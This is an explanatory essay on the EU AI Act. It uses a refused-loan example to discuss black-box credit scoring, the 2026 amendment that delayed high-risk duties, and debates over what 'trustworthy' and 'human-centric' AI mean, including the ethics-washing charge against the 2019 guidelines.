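# Trustworthy and human-centred AI in EU law, and the problem of black-box systems

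## The EU's AI rules and the machine-learning systems they cover

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages until 2028, and has the declared aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The inner workings of many systems it covers are hard to understand, even for the people who built them. Suppose a woman with a steady income applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan, and the bank turns her down because its software gives her a score below the cut-off. When she asks why, the clerk, the clerk's manager and the analyst who looks after the software can all see the score and the cut-off, but none of them can tell her what in her application produced the score.

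The woman is invented, but regulators have dealt with complaints like hers. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 on a financial company, reported in the office's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). Software had rejected several customers' credit card applications without human involvement, although their credit was good. When the customers asked for reasons, the company told them too little. It accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not worked hard to fix its procedures. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, concluded from such cases that anyone who uses software to make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. The fine was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which is older than the AI Act and applies alongside it.

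### How a trained model comes by its rules

In a contrasting earlier case, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for much the same failing, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reported. A customer with a good credit score and a high regular income had applied online for a credit card. The bank added data from outside sources, and its algorithm rejected the application without giving a specific reason. According to the NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a notice from Moldova's data protection authority, the algorithm used criteria and rules that the bank had defined itself. The bank could therefore presumably have found the rule that the customer had failed and told the customer what it was.

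A trained model contains no such line. Its developer starts with records of old loans. Each record holds what the bank knew when it lent (income, debts, missed payments, years in the job) and what happened afterwards, written as y = 1 if the borrower defaulted and y = 0 if the borrower repaid. The developer also picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers in it, known as weights or parameters. One of the simplest, logistic regression, looks like this:

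p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the facts about the borrower, b and the w's (the weights) are the adjustable numbers, and p is the estimated probability of default. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the estimates worthless. The training program takes a past loan, calculates p, and measures the error against what happened, commonly as −ln p for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid. For a borrower who defaulted, an estimate of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, while an estimate of 0.6 gives 0.51. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For this formula, that means subtracting a small multiple of (p − y)xⱼ from wⱼ, where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. The program repeats this for each loan, and after many passes through the records the weights settle. Finally,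 the developer tests the formula on loans not used in training to find out how well it predicts.

People choose the records, the type of formula and the measure of error, and those choices matter a great deal. Here "learned" means only that a calculation then produces the rules, so nobody writes one such as "refuse anyone with three missed payments".

Learned rules can still be readable. If a logistic regression has a dozen weights, an analyst can see how much the missed payments raised the woman's estimate and how much her income lowered it. Larger formulas are harder to follow. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate calculations. A small one might take 30 facts about a borrower through two layers of 100 units each. It would already have 13,301 adjustable numbers, and the effect of any one of them would depend on the others. The analyst can print them all out,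 but none of them stands for "too much debt". The scoring system is then a black box in the simplest sense, because the people concerned can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

The bank still knows from its tests how often the score predicts correctly across thousands of borrowers. So it can have good grounds for relying on the score in general but no explanation to give this applicant.

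The AI Act covers more than machine learning. Its definition includes systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and an annex added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, has one code for expert and knowledge-based systems and separate codes for machine learning. But the Act's recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) exclude software that only executes rules defined solely by people. The Berlin bank's algorithm may well fall outside the Act for this reason, although the GDPR still applied to it.

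### From the 2018 strategy to the Act

The EU began developing its AI policy several years before it had a statute. In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy that promised investment and an ethical and legal framework. That June it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* followed in April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, but EU policy took its terms from them, including their description of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. In February 2020 the Commission moved towards legislation with a White Paper that suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses. The paper also listed opacity, the "black box effect", among the features of AI that make it hard to check compliance with existing law.

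The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, still gives this worry as the leading reason for having rules. It says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then made several changes. The largest in hindsight was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. Tristan Marcelin of the Parliament's research service gives this history in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last revised in October 2026. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette,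 on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

### What the Act regulates, and whom

The Act bans practices in its highest risk category. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth, added this year, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

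Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, the tier below banned practices. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside check. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. AI is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing creditworthiness. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. This exception is not available for credit scoring, because the Act keeps every Annex III system that profiles individuals in the high-risk class, and rating a person's creditworthiness is profiling. Annex III expressly exempts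 software for detecting financial fraud.

The Act requires disclosure for some systems. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems. The Act imposes almost no obligations on most other software, such as spam filters.

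The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from this scale, according to their capability, because nobody can know in advance how a customer will use a large language model. All providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find.

If the bank in the refused-loan example bought its scoring software from a specialist firm, the firm is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The woman is an affected person, a term the Act doesn't define but which roughly means someone about whom an organisation decides with the help of an AI system. She has no contract with the software firm and may never learn its name. A bank that builds a scoring model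 for its own use is both provider and deployer. The provider has the heavier duties and must document, test and check the system before marketing it, while the deployer must follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of overseeing the system.

National authorities would supervise the bank. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and many of the systems that their makers build on them. However, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists AI used by financial institutions among the exceptions.

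### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in a package that became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to begin. The new dates are as follows.

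| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; governance; penalties, except fines on providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the disclosure duties; fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for content generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
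| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025; deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, credit scoring included |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
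| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border, visa and police databases |

The loan applicant may still lack protection after December 2027, because the new duties will not apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. If the software firm has lawfully sold even one copy of its scoring system before that date, it may go on selling the same type and model without additional obligations. A private bank could therefore use an old, unchanged scoring system for years beyond 2027. How often this will happen depends partly on what counts as a significant change. Banks retrain their scoring models as the economy shifts, and the amended article contains no rule on whether retraining with fresh data counts as one.

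Besides changing dates, the amendment relaxed the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies altogether, and Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. The amendment also lets banks and other deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though they have no duty to look for it.

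In the recitals, the legislators gave two reasons for the delay. Member states had been slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before marketing. The harmonised standards were also not ready. These are European technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. The legislators argued that without these standards, compliance would cost far more than planned.

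The record supports the second complaint. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. This is good evidence that August 2026 was too early, and it gives little assurance that the standards will be ready by December 2027. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but if the standards bodies are late again, either the duties will apply without the standards or the legislators will have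 to postpone them again.

Banks were relieved by the delay, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, though the disclosure rules for chatbots would still start in August. Others were less pleased, for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems to begin with, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only bought itself time. This description seems right for credit scoring, at least, whether or not the Act demands too much, because the requirements that will apply to the woman's bank in 2027 are largely those that would have applied in 2026. The European Parliament presented this continuity as a merit. In *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the June vote, it stated that the purpose was to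 help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

The amendment did change the structure of the rules for machinery. It removed machines from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection unsettled. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, with no record afterwards to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other regulated products such as AI-assisted surgical robots, but the Commission has yet to write them. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in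 the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee.

The wider dispute is over the EU's entire drive to simplify its digital laws. Industry calls the drive too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far, as Stan (2026) reported in July in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. The dispute has since moved on to data protection. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a separate data omnibus, which would weaken data protection and open up personal data for training AI, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

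## What "trustworthy" means in EU policy

None of these amendments changed the word "trustworthy". Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is still to improve the EU's internal market and promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act defines many terms, including "provider" and "deep fake", but not "trustworthy". Readers have to look for its meaning in the guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019.

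### The 2019 guidelines

The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text the following April, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The top layer of the text consists of the three components that EU policy took over. A system must be lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable law; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, meaning that it is sound both technically and in its social setting. The group wrote very little about lawfulness. It assumed that developers would obey existing law and concentrated on the other two components.

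The group then derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm. Fairness means a just distribution of benefits and burdens without unfair bias, and a real chance to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability requires openness about what a system can do and, as far as possible, an explanation of its decisions for the people they affect. The woman whose bank refused her a loan could appeal to both fairness and explicability, because she can hardly contest the refusal if nobody can tell her why it was made.

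The principles can conflict. A credit model that predicts defaults more accurately may keep people from taking loans they can't repay but be harder to explain. The group told developers to weigh such conflicts openly and document their decisions. But it said some rights, including human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise" (quoted in Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*). It also said developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

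The group then turned the principles into seven requirements for AI systems: human control, technical robustness, proper handling of data, transparency, fair treatment, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

The last part was a list of questions that an organisation could use to check its own system. Companies and public bodies tried out a first version between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the group published the final one, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so the people who built or bought the system answer the questions, and nobody outside has to check their answers. Some of the questions also leave the hardest part to the person answering. Developers using the 2019 version had to say whether they could measure if their system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate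 predictions", and a bank, for example, would have had to decide for itself how many was unacceptable.

### How much of it became law

The legislators included the seven requirements in the preamble to the EU AI Act, in Recital 27 (unofficially titled *Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*). They called the requirements "non-binding ethical principles" and said that they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The recital does not include the four original principles.

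The recital paraphrases the requirements, sometimes in weaker terms. In 2019 the group wanted decisions explained in a manner adapted to the person concerned, while the recital refers to "appropriate traceability and explainability". The group also wanted developers to avoid unfair bias, but the recital mentions only biases that EU or national law already prohibits. The recital lists accountability as one of the seven requirements but, unlike the other six, does not define it.

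Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that the guidelines are highly relevant to applying the Act, since Recital 7 also refers to them. Article 13, for example, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output. A judge deciding how much transparency is sufficient could consult the guidelines.

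Much of what the group asked for also has a binding counterpart in the articles themselves.

| Requirement, and what the group meant by it | Binding rules in the Act | No binding rule in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight: people make informed decisions and keep control | Art. 14 (oversight built into high-risk systems); Art. 26 (competent overseers); Art. 5 (ban on harmful manipulation) | Support for informed choice in ordinary software |
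| Technical robustness and safety: accuracy, security, a fallback plan | Art. 9 (risk management); Art. 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Accuracy of most systems outside the high-risk class |
| Privacy and data governance: protected, good-quality data | Art. 10 (quality of training data), with the GDPR covering privacy | Data quality outside the high-risk class |
| Transparency: traceable systems, explained decisions, no disguised machines | Arts. 11–13 (documentation, logs, instructions); Art. 50 (disclosure); Art. 86 (explanation) | Openness about business models |
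| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: no unfair bias, access for disabled people, a say for those concerned | Art. 10 (search for bias in the data); Art. 16 (accessibility) | Involving affected groups in the design, which Art. 95 leaves to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being: benefit to all, including future generations | Art. 53 (energy use in the documentation of general-purpose models) | Nearly everything else, again left to Art. 95 |
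| Accountability: audits, clear responsibility, redress | Art. 17 (quality management); Art. 43 (conformity assessment); Art. 85 (complaints); Art. 99 (fines) | Compensation for people harmed |

Most of these articles bind only high-risk systems, and so will not apply before December 2027. Costa (2024), in *Building on the EU's unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, wrote that most efforts towards ethical AI still seemed to be non-binding. This understates the obligations on high-risk systems but is roughly right for everything else. Societal and environmental well-being is the only requirement that has almost no legal force anywhere. A provider can meet every duty in the table for a high-risk system without assessing whether the system benefits society.

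The Open Knowledge Foundation divides the seven requirements into those about an AI system's technical performance and those about the oversight around it, and finds the second group much larger. It accepts the requirements but objects to putting both kinds under one label, since they pose very different challenges. For example, an engineer can test whether a credit score is accurate, but testing the software can't establish whether a rejected applicant can get a wrong score corrected, because that depends on the bank's staff and the supervisory authority.

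### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability and acceptable risk

Some of the disagreement over the EU's term comes from confusing four concepts. Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to someone else without being certain what they will do. Trustworthiness means deserving that attitude. Either can exist without the other, since people can trust a swindler and distrust an honest doctor. Reliability means performing as expected, and people judge it by past performance. An acceptable risk is a danger that a regulator, or someone the regulator leaves the decision to, considers tolerable.

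Suppose the bank tests its credit score on 10,000 old loans, 9,500 to people with long credit histories in the country and 500 to recent immigrants. The score predicts correctly for 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, so 9,325 predictions are correct, or about 93 per cent overall. Most of the 200 mistakes about immigrants concern people who repaid but whom the bank would have refused based on the score. The score is reliable by the bank's own measure, and customers may well trust it, but it is not trustworthy in the sense of the 2019 guidelines because it is unfair to the immigrants. It is harder to say whether the risk is acceptable, because Article 10 will oblige the provider to look for such bias and take suitable measures, but the Act has no figure for how large a gap may remain.

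A city's chatbot for tax questions might answer courteously but get one answer in five wrong, and people may still trust it. Laux and colleagues describe a study by Naomi Aoki in which Japanese respondents had more initial trust in government chatbots for tax and waste-sorting questions than for questions about parenting, where they wanted judgement and empathy. The error-prone tax chatbot would be neither reliable nor trustworthy, yet the Act requires little more than that users know they are talking to a machine, because the accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems. The legislators have in effect accepted the risk for everyone in advance.

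### Whether software can be trusted at all

A number of philosophers regard "trustworthy AI" as a category mistake, like a "sincere thermometer". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that is capable of being trusted can be trustworthy.
2. To trust someone is more than to predict what they will do. It is to expect them to act out of goodwill or because they ought to, so that they betray us if they let us down.
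3. An AI system has no feelings and cannot bear moral responsibility, so it cannot betray anyone.
4. Therefore an AI system can be reliable but never trustworthy.

Ryan's argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which he defends by contrasting betrayal with disappointment. We are disappointed when the lift is out of order or the dog has torn up the couch, but we feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan also borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Some theorists hold that trust is just a well-founded prediction, a standard AI can easily meet. But the employer can meet it too, so Ryan concludes that these theorists are describing reliance rather than trust.

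Ryan supports the third premise with a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur does not drive through a red light even though the passenger's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The passenger feels let down, but Tavani concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's programming did not allow it to do anything else.

In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) had reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers. AI is a set of software techniques and has no human peers, so nobody can trust it. She adds that nobody should need to, because we can measure how likely a system is to do its task and hold the people behind it to account when it causes damage. She argues that AI's complexity does not prevent this, since brains are far more inscrutable than software,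 yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why.

The most direct reply rejects Ryan's second premise. *Beyond the algorithm* describes Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion's theory, which defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill makes someone more trustworthy but isn't necessary. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a record of doing successfully. If it is strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of obligation, it is as trustworthy as it can be. This definition distinguishes trustworthiness from reliability, since a system can behave predictably and still fail to do what it is for. But it makes trustworthiness depend heavily on who chose the function. A credit model that a bank designed purely to protect its profits,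 and that consistently does so, would count as trustworthy however it treated the immigrants in the example, which can't be what the EU means by the word.

A more modest reply is that the phrase is shorthand. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Ryan does not object to trusting people or organisations, and acknowledges that the expert group wanted the designers, the organisations and the wider social system to be trustworthy as well as the technology. Ryan objects to calling the technology itself trustworthy.

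I think the objection is right about the literal meaning of the words, but this matters less for the law than one might expect, because the Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on software. Bryson's own proposals for making people accountable (logs, documented tests, monitoring after release) are close to what the Act demands of high-risk systems. This does not settle Ryan's worry that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers escape blame. There is a little evidence for a related effect. Laux and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was. But nobody in those experiments had called the algorithm trustworthy.

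### Acceptable risk in place of trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that people can trust AI, but they object to how the EU decides that a system deserves trust. They wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the wording they criticise is also in the final Act. According to its recitals, high-risk systems should pass a conformity assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Article 9 requires that the risk remaining in such a system be "judged to be acceptable". In practice, then, a system counts as trustworthy once somebody has found its remaining risks acceptable.

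Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The provider runs the risk management and, for most Annex III uses, also carries out the conformity assessment, so the judge is usually the company that wants to sell the system. When an outside body does the assessment, the provider chooses and pays it, and Laux and colleagues fear that such bodies will be lenient to win repeat business. They also argue that expertise is no substitute for giving the people affected a say. A statistician can establish that the credit score is wrong about 200 of 500 immigrants, but whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question, and the immigrants have as good a claim to be heard on it as the statistician.

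Finally, they hold that people and institutions establish trustworthiness gradually, through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that it makes no sense to certify a complex system as trustworthy before anyone has used it.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the Act more favourably, as building an environment in which people can trust AI systems by relying on others to vouch for them. Few people who buy a kettle test its wiring. They rely on the CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules, and on the authorities who police the marking's use. High-risk AI systems will carry the same marking as a proxy for trustworthiness.

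This reply answers the point about time fairly well. Providers must keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, and the final Act, unlike the proposal, gives affected persons rights to complain and to obtain an explanation. The reply is weaker on the question of who judges. If a provider has assessed its own credit-scoring software, the marking reflects the provider's opinion of its own product, at least until an authority investigates. The loan applicant won't see the marking, because it is on the bank's software.

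### The charge of ethics washing

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, attacked its guidelines in the week they appeared. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", for much the same reason as Ryan. Metzinger also alleged that the talk of trustworthiness was really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

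The accusation rests partly on the group's membership. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry representatives, including those from lobby associations, and four ethics experts among the 52 members. The accusation also rests on changes to the draft. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. They listed autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and the final version contains neither it nor "non-negotiable". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, was also disappointed.

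Klöver and Fanta rely heavily on members who were unhappy with the result, and the head of Digitaleurope, the lobby association at the centre of their account, declined to comment. Some of their details also complicate the story. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, shrank to a footnote, but the members who threatened to resign over it were two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi. The passage that exempts human dignity from any balancing is still there, so Metzinger was not quite right to complain that no non-negotiable principle survived. That passage is much vaguer than a ban on scoring citizens, though, so a company could more easily persuade itself that it had complied.

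One reply to Metzinger is that the EU did go on to regulate AI. The European Commission stated that the seven requirements were guiding its legislative steps, and the Act now addresses most of the red lines. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are dealing with a machine. Autonomous weapons are the only red line it leaves out entirely, because it exempts military AI.

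The guidelines did not prevent a law, but they may have delayed one. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. More than eight years will have passed between the guidelines and the first binding duties for high-risk systems. That wait proves little by itself, since a contested law on a new technology could have taken as long anyway, and much of the recent delay has to do with late standards.

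Metzinger's view was more mixed than the slogan suggests, since the op-ed also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. A year later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member of the expert group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable" but complained that the Commission had used the group's few ethicists as a fig leaf. They called for more and better ethics, including professorships across Europe. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) notes that other scholars similarly warn against letting criticism of ethics washing become a dismissal of ethics itself.

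The problem could return now that there is a law. Brodersen and colleagues warn that organisations may treat the Act as a box-ticking exercise and appear to comply without finding or reducing actual harms.

### Whether a law can create trust

The EU wants people to trust AI partly so that they will use it. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that most AI guidelines likewise treat trust as a means to other things, such as realising the technology's benefits, and that they do not distinguish between trust in people, institutions and machines. According to *Regulating for trust* (2023), such policies, in Europe and elsewhere, rest on the belief that the right regulation can shape trust in AI.

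There is little evidence for that belief. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on trust and AI in the public sector. They found 541 papers, of which 71 were relevant and only nine were empirical studies of what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI. None of the nine had participants from the EU. Their results were also mixed. In one study, people gave more weight to forecasts from algorithms than to those from human experts. In another, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to bring a case before an algorithmic judge. Chinese citizens who had just used a tax authority's voice robot showed no significant change in their trust in government.

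These three studies measured reactions to AI systems, but none tested whether a law affected those reactions. Experience elsewhere suggests that a law may not increase trust. The UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping to show that scientists were trustworthy, but the reports seem only to have increased mistrust. In 2025, Brodersen and colleagues still found limited evidence on how assessments of trustworthiness affect public trust in AI in real clinical use.

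*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) raises a different difficulty, that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but has no explicit policy goal for human trust, whether between people or in institutions. The essay's subtitle suggests that the Act therefore "risks displaced trust". This fits a worry in the earlier objections, that people will trust a product or a label instead of asking about the company and the authority behind it. Still, there is a case for the omission. A legislature can force companies to behave in a more trustworthy way, but it cannot order citizens to trust them, and raising trust in the tax chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong would do harm.

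Assuring people that a human is involved in a decision is the best-supported way of raising trust, but it is also one of the easiest to abuse. In another of Aoki's experiments, on care plans for nursing-care users in Japan, more respondents preferred a plan made with AI to one made without it if they were assured that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that this assurance may raise trust even when the human has little or no influence on the outcome.

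## What "human-centred" means, and human oversight as its main safeguard

A promise that a human is still involved is attractive partly because it sounds "human-centric", the other word in the Act's stated aim. The Act does not define that word either. The nearest thing to a definition is in the preamble, where Recital 6 (read here in ai-act-law.eu's unofficial copy, *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*) says that AI should be "a tool for people" that ultimately serves to increase their well-being. The Commission had used almost the same words in an April 2019 communication on human-centric AI, which accompanied the expert group's guidelines and added that AI is not an end in itself. The recital also ties AI to the values in the EU treaties and to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a system that made most people happier by humiliating a few would not be human-centric in the EU's sense.

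### Three meanings of the word

For engineers, "human-centred" describes a design method, which the international standard ISO 9241-210 sets out for interactive systems such as software. Designers study the system's users and the setting in which they will use it, work out what they need, build a prototype and test it with them. Then they change whatever failed and test again. The method is good, but a system designed this way can be pleasant to use and still serve a bad purpose.

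People also use "human-centred" for any arrangement in which a human takes part in the decision, such as a recruiter confirming each rejection. This meaning covers who decides, but not how carefully or in whose interest.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The developer watched the chain's recruiters and redesigned the interface four times, until the recruiters could sort 300 applications in an hour instead of two days. The recruiters like the tool and still choose whom to interview, usually from the top 30 names. A man who spent three years caring for his father ranks 212th because the software marks applicants down for gaps in employment. He receives a standard rejection email that gives no reasons and no address for objections.

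The tool does very well by the engineering method if "human" means "user". The standard uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to include other people whom a system affects, although it notes that the two terms are often synonyms in practice. The tool nominally keeps a human in the decision, but no recruiter has read the man's CV. The tool is hard to defend as human-centred in the EU's sense, because the man is one of the people it should serve and he cannot contest a result that may be unfair.

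The recital does not specify whose well-being comes first when an AI system helps recruiters but harms an applicant. The reference to fundamental rights helps somewhat, since saving recruiters time is a poor justification for discrimination, but it leaves many ordinary conflicts unresolved.

### Objections to the term

The example supports the complaint that "human-centric" is too vague to guide anyone. Almost any product serves some humans, so the supermarket's supplier could honestly call its product human-centric. A defender can fairly reply that recitals don't have to decide cases, because the articles do that. But then the word has only as much force as the articles give it.

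The term "human-centred" may also lead people to think of one human at a time. If hiring software ranks carers, most of whom are women, below other applicants with the same skills, each carer sees only their own rejection email and cannot see the pattern. The recital is broader, since the treaty values it refers to include equality between women and men and the rights of minorities. In practice, other bodies can also act for groups. WIDE+ (2025), a European feminist network, reported on a panel that considered what equality and human rights bodies could do about discrimination on several grounds at once in AI-assisted hiring. The report called for measures where the anti-discrimination directives, the GDPR and the AI Act overlap.

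The expert group wrote in the glossary to its 2019 guidelines that a human-centric approach also involves considering the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. Recital 6 does not mention the environment or animals, but Article 1 of the Act includes environmental protection in its aims. The concept can therefore cover more than the humans alive today, although the legislators put little of this into binding rules.

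### Manipulation and fundamental rights

A system that manipulates people uses them as tools, which reverses the relationship Recital 6 describes. Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the threshold is high. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and thereby cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system that has this effect is banned even if distorting people's behaviour was not its objective. A parallel ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

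A lending app might learn to push expensive loans late at night to people already in debt, using a false countdown to make them sign. Both bans would probably apply if the loans did serious harm. An advertisement that merely appeals to the emotions would be lawful. Article 5 would not ban the supermarket's software either, because rejecting someone is not manipulating them.

Article 27 deals with less extreme dangers. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe:

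- the process in which they will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how they will carry out human oversight;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

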